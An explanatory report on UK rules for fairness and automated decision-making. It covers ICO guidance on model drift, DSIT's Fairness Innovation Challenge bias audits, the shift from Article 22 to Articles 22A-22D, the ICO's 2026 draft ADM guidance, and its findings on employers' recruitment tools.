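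A model that was fair at launch may become unfair through drift, and the ICO describes three kinds. Covariate drift is a change in the people or data the model is used on, for example if the bank starts to advertise to students. Label drift is a change in how common each outcome is, such as a rise in the share of applicants the model marks for approval. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome. For example, if interest rates rise, an income that used to cover the repayments may no longer do so.

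Any of these may affect one group more than others, so the ICO advises the bank to keep monitoring results by group, and more often where mistakes do more harm. The bank should also watch for feedback loops. If the model rejects most applicants from one area, the bank gets little new evidence about whether people there repay, and a retrained model will probably go on rejecting them. Human reviewers and a simple way for applicants to contest decisions may catch some of these errors.

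Another risk is "function creep", where an organisation uses a system for something other than its original purpose. A bank that used its loan model to screen tenants would have no evidence that the model was accurate or fair for that task, and might breach the purpose limitation principle.

The bank should plan from the start for how it will retire the system, which may become necessary if the model misses its benchmarks, no longer serves its purpose or causes harm. When it retires the system, it should erase or anonymise the personal data in a way that an outsider can verify. The ICO recommends a replacement plan for systems that cannot be allowed to fail, such as those that handle payments between banks.

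### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

The UK government has since paid for a practical trial of many of these methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched a grant competition in 2023 with the funding agency Innovate UK, supported by the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (3 December 2025), the competition gave over £465,000 to four projects, which finished in March 2025.

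The Open University examined a system that predicts its students' performance and alerts their tutors. It measured equal opportunity and the difference in rates of positive predictions, and found gender and disability bias that varied between course modules. The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text. It found no significant disparity between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, though adding large numbers or a strong positive statement could change the model's ratings. These results are hard to reconcile with DSIT's claim that all four projects detected some bias.

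King's College London studied a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. In tests on more than 10,000 patient records, the model performed worse for people with short medical records, who were often younger. Women were also under-represented in the training data because doctors had been less likely to identify cardiac arrest in them. The team redesigned the model to include clinical guidelines instead of collecting more data. The new model performed stably across records of different lengths, and clinicians agreed with it about 90% of the time. The stable performance is good evidence that the redesign helped patients with short records, but the agreement rate is weaker evidence of fairness to women because the bias began with clinicians' judgements.

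The fourth project, by Coefficient Systems with Bays Consulting, tested how large language models rank CVs. The team generated 1,268 names to represent different demographic groups. For each of four jobs, it used a language model to write eight CVs that differed only in the name, then asked each model under test to rank them. It repeated this 200 times per job for each model. These figures come from DSIT's description of the project, but elsewhere in the same report DSIT refers to 768 CVs and nine models without explaining the difference.

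The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction depended on the job. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources job, and Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineer job. This supports the ICO's advice to test a model for the controller's intended use, because an average across jobs could hide opposite biases. DSIT does not report how large the effects were.

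Other experiments suggest that such results may not generalise widely. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found that language models favoured CVs with female names when choosing between two candidates, but not when scoring CVs one at a time. Coefficient's models ranked eight CVs together, so they might behave differently in software that scores each applicant separately. The team compared models by their disparate impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by another's. Ratios of this kind were too imprecise to support strong conclusions in the research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*.

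DSIT's broader findings suggest that Annex A had not solved the main practical problems. For legal, ethical and practical reasons, organisations still struggled to get the demographic data they needed to test for bias. DSIT promotes synthetic data as a partial answer, but while Coefficient's invented CVs show how names affect a model's output, they cannot show how the model treats a company's real applicants, whose education and work histories also differ. DSIT also says proxies could be useful where demographic data are missing, although the ICO had concluded a year earlier that inferred data would not be accurate enough to monitor recruitment tools for bias.

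DSIT also found that organisations lacked guidance on how to select fairness metrics, more than two years after the ICO told them to choose according to context. The Open University's team, for example, chose its two metrics after considering how serious each type of error was for students and what gaps in results already existed between groups. A small company may find it difficult to do this much work.

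Methods for reducing bias can themselves create legal risk. DSIT warns that reweighing data to favour a disadvantaged group may count as positive discrimination, and that purely technical fixes may breach equality law. The ICO also says in its fairness chapter that some technical methods may contradict non-discrimination law. Yet in Annex A it suggests reweighing data and changing labels without saying when these methods would be lawful. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's comments in DSIT's report do not settle this either, so a bank that wants to use these methods will need separate advice on the Equality Act.

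## Decisions made without a human, and what counts as human review

When the ICO published its fairness chapter in March 2023, Article 22 of the UK GDPR generally barred solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that had legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a person housing benefit has a legal effect, while declining a mortgage application or offering someone a job has a similarly significant effect. A controller could fully automate such a decision only if this was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person explicitly consented.

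The ICO treated Article 22 as a fairness safeguard. It read the three exceptions as cases where something else made automation fair, such as the person's agreement or a law with suitable protections. Even then, the controller had to tell people about the processing, give them a simple way to challenge a decision or ask for a human, and check regularly that the system worked as intended. In Annex A, the ICO added that some decisions need a case-by-case approach because of their scale or their social and legal consequences, and that statistics cannot solve every problem.

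### Three questions about a hiring tool

Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 graduate jobs. An AI tool scores every applicant's written answers, the top 500 get interviews, and managers choose whom to hire. The ICO gives controllers three questions to work out whether a system like this makes solely automated decisions.

The company must first identify the actual decision, which is the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. Its managers decide for the 500 people they interview, since they make the job offers, but the tool's score is the decision for the other 9,500, who lose their chance when it scores them.

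The company must also consider when a human acts. An assistant might upload all 10,000 applications and type in the candidates' exam grades, but the ICO does not count supplying data as meaningful involvement. The assistant has not judged any outcome, and the tool would give the same scores whoever did the typing. For the same reason, the ICO says that human review should in most cases come after the machine's output, when there is a score to disagree with, and relate to the actual outcome.

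The last question is about context, which includes how reviewers interact with the system, which options its design creates or removes, and what human process it replaces. If the company gave one recruiter two eight-hour days to confirm the 9,500 rejections, she would have about six seconds for each. If her screen also had a button to reject everyone below the cut-off, she would probably press it. The rejections would then be automated in practice, even though a human had nominally made them.

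### When the reviewer trusts the machine too much

More time might not solve the problem. In Annex A, the ICO warns of automation bias, which leads reviewers to overestimate a system's credibility even when it is inaccurate. Reviewers may also be unable to judge how accurate a prediction is. The ICO therefore wants controllers to monitor how accurate the human and the AI system are together, and how reviewers affect the results. If the recruiter moved mostly men from the reject pile to the interview list, the list could become unbalanced even if the tool's own selections were balanced.

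The ICO also tells controllers to record each time a reviewer overrides the system, so that they can evaluate both the reviewer and the system. A recruiter who never overrides a screening tool may have an excellent tool, or she may not be reading the applications. The company could find out by having a second recruiter judge a sample of the applications without seeing the tool's scores.

Controllers must also give people a simple, transparent way to contest decisions they think are unfair. The ICO recommends counting these challenges, partly because they can show that a model needs retraining. It points out that decisions by a "black box" model are harder to contest, since applicants can't easily dispute reasoning they can't see.

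### What changed on 5 February 2026

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old rule with Articles 22A to 22D. A controller may now make significant, solely automated decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, if it has a lawful basis, uses no special category data and puts safeguards in place. It cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a lawful basis that covers a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes and does not require the controller to weigh the effect on people.

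The old rule left the graduate employer few lawful ways to reject applicants automatically, because the ICO considers consent and contract unlikely to be appropriate grounds for processing in most recruitment. The employer may now be able to rely on its legitimate interests, if it weighs them against the applicants' interests.

The safeguards in Article 22C require the controller to give people information about the decisions it has taken about them and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions.

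Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions based even partly on special category data. The controller must meet one of two conditions:

- the decision rests entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly agreed to the controller processing
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing also meets the "substantial public interest" condition in Article 9(2)(g)

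The first condition includes the word "entirely", so an applicant who consented to the use of her health data, but not of the rest of her application, would not have given enough consent. Because the general rule includes the word "partly", an employer that cannot tell whether its tool infers religion or health cannot be sure which rule applies.

Article 22A adds the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to the UK GDPR but defines it only by requiring controllers to consider how far a decision depends on profiling. The Act requires less of the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The recruiter with six seconds per applicant would have such an opportunity, but that is not enough under Article 22A.

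Under Article 22D, ministers may make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. They may also add to the safeguards, but they cannot use this power to amend Article 22C.

The new articles do not apply to decisions made before 5 February, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The 2023 chapter therefore remains a guide to the law on older decisions, and some of it still holds for later ones.

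| The ICO's position in 2023 | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solely automated significant decisions need a contract, legal authority or explicit consent | No longer the law for ordinary data; a similar restriction remains for special category data |
| Controllers must inform people and let them challenge decisions or ask for a human | Still the law, now under Article 22C |
| Controllers must regularly check that the system works as intended | Not on the Article 22C list, but the fairness principle still supports it |
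| Supplying data does not count as meaningful involvement | Still the ICO's view |
| People must be able to contest decisions in a timely manner | Still the ICO's view, under both the new articles and the fairness principle |

The advice on automation bias and overrides also still holds, because it is based on the fairness principle, which applies whether or not a human makes the final decision.

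### The draft guidance of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published a draft update of its separate guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). In one chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it sets out what a person should do, or be able to do, for their involvement to be meaningful:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
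- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. If the graduate employer checked a random 5% of its 9,500 rejections, 475 applicants might get it and the other 9,025 would not. Spot checks could help the company find bias, but the new articles would still apply to the unchecked decisions.

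The draft is clearer than the 2023 chapter about when human review must happen. The 2023 chapter said that review should normally come after "the automated decision", which could be read as allowing a human to review a rejection after the applicant has received it. The draft says that the human must act before the controller applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Designing the system does not count as review, because it happens long before anyone applies.

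The ICO treats review after a decision separately and calls it human intervention. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the ICO's draft, describes this as the safeguard people can invoke once a machine has made a decision about them. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and should consider any new evidence the person provides. Controllers should train reviewers on the system's risks, including bias and discrimination. If reviewers regularly overturn decisions, the system may be faulty.

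People also need to know why the system decided as it did, and a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone whose loan application fails might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The controller must respond to a challenge without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. In recruitment, the employer may fill the job before it answers, so the requirement that people can contest decisions in a timely manner arguably calls for a faster reply.

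The draft does not count some automatic filtering as decision-making. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO does not regard the machine that enforces this rule as making a decision. It applies the same reasoning to "kill questions" in recruitment, which automatically reject applicants who lack the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. This is sensible for legal requirements, but a crude rule can be as unfair as a complicated model. Automatically rejecting anyone with a career break would disadvantage many mothers, yet on the ICO's reasoning it might fall outside Articles 22A to 22D. The employer would still have to comply with the fairness principle and the Equality Act.

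No final version appears to be public as of early December 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the ICO's *ADM Guidance Consultation*, and on 13 November the ICO still described its guidance on AI and ADM as "forthcoming". On the draft's front page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO says that it will withdraw the previous version only when it has finalised the new one, and that the guidance will inform the planned statutory code.

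### What the ICO found among employers

*Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published on the same day as the draft, uses evidence gathered from employers between March 2025 and January 2026, when the old Article 22 still applied.

Most of these employers believed that their tools merely supported human decisions, but *Meaningful human involvement*, the chapter on human review in the ICO's report, describes evidence that suggested otherwise. Employers usually required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and choose who advanced. However, managers often seemed unlikely to examine the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

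In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions.

Employers that did not recognise these decisions as automated had not put the required safeguards in place. Most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed was also too vague for candidates to understand properly how employers were using their data. However, many employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting recruitment decisions, which they could adapt.

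The findings on bias monitoring are harder to interpret. In its summary, the ICO credits only a few employers with regular bias reviews, but in a later chapter, *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, it says "many employers" reported good practices, including continuous monitoring and monthly bias reviews. Some employers may have monitored their tools without fully assessing whether the process was fair, but the ICO gives no counts that would settle this. It also describes an employer with no evidence of periodic bias checks and no record of how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates rated red.

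A sample of about 30 volunteers can show that some British employers make automated decisions without realising it, and how this happens, but not what share of employers do so. Employers willing to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the problem is probably worse among other employers, though the ICO cannot confirm this from its sample. The ICO also studied processes rather than outcomes, so it did not measure whether any group of candidates was harmed.

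The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO told employers to either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards. It wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions, and all of them committed to acting on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

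### Arguments over the looser rule

Before the Act passed, Pinsent Masons reported that the government wanted to make automated decisions easier as part of its effort to promote economic growth through AI. Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment had shortened hiring times and improved staff retention, though the ICO did not test these claims. Members of the public in the ICO's research accepted that automation could make decisions fairer and more consistent but worried that it could introduce new biases.

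*Recruitment rewired* offers another argument for the change. The old restrictions did little for candidates whose employers wrongly thought a manager was deciding. Under the new rule, an employer has less reason to claim that a hurried manager makes the decisions, because it can admit to automating them and offer the safeguards.

However, those safeguards depend heavily on people using them. The old rule stopped many automated decisions before they happened, while the new one often leaves the person affected to object afterwards. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware of AI's role in decisions about them, and the ICO found vague privacy information. Both are serious problems for the new approach. The duty to tell people about each decision should help, but only if employers recognise that they are making automated decisions.

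Individual challenges are also a poor way to find discrimination. At an ICO roundtable, unnamed trade unions and civil society groups argued that employers should routinely monitor and report aggregated data instead of focusing on whether particular people were treated fairly. A rejected applicant who disputes her score cannot tell from it whether the tool rejects women more often than men. Article 22C does not expressly require employers to check this, so the ICO's case for such monitoring still rests mainly on the fairness principle.
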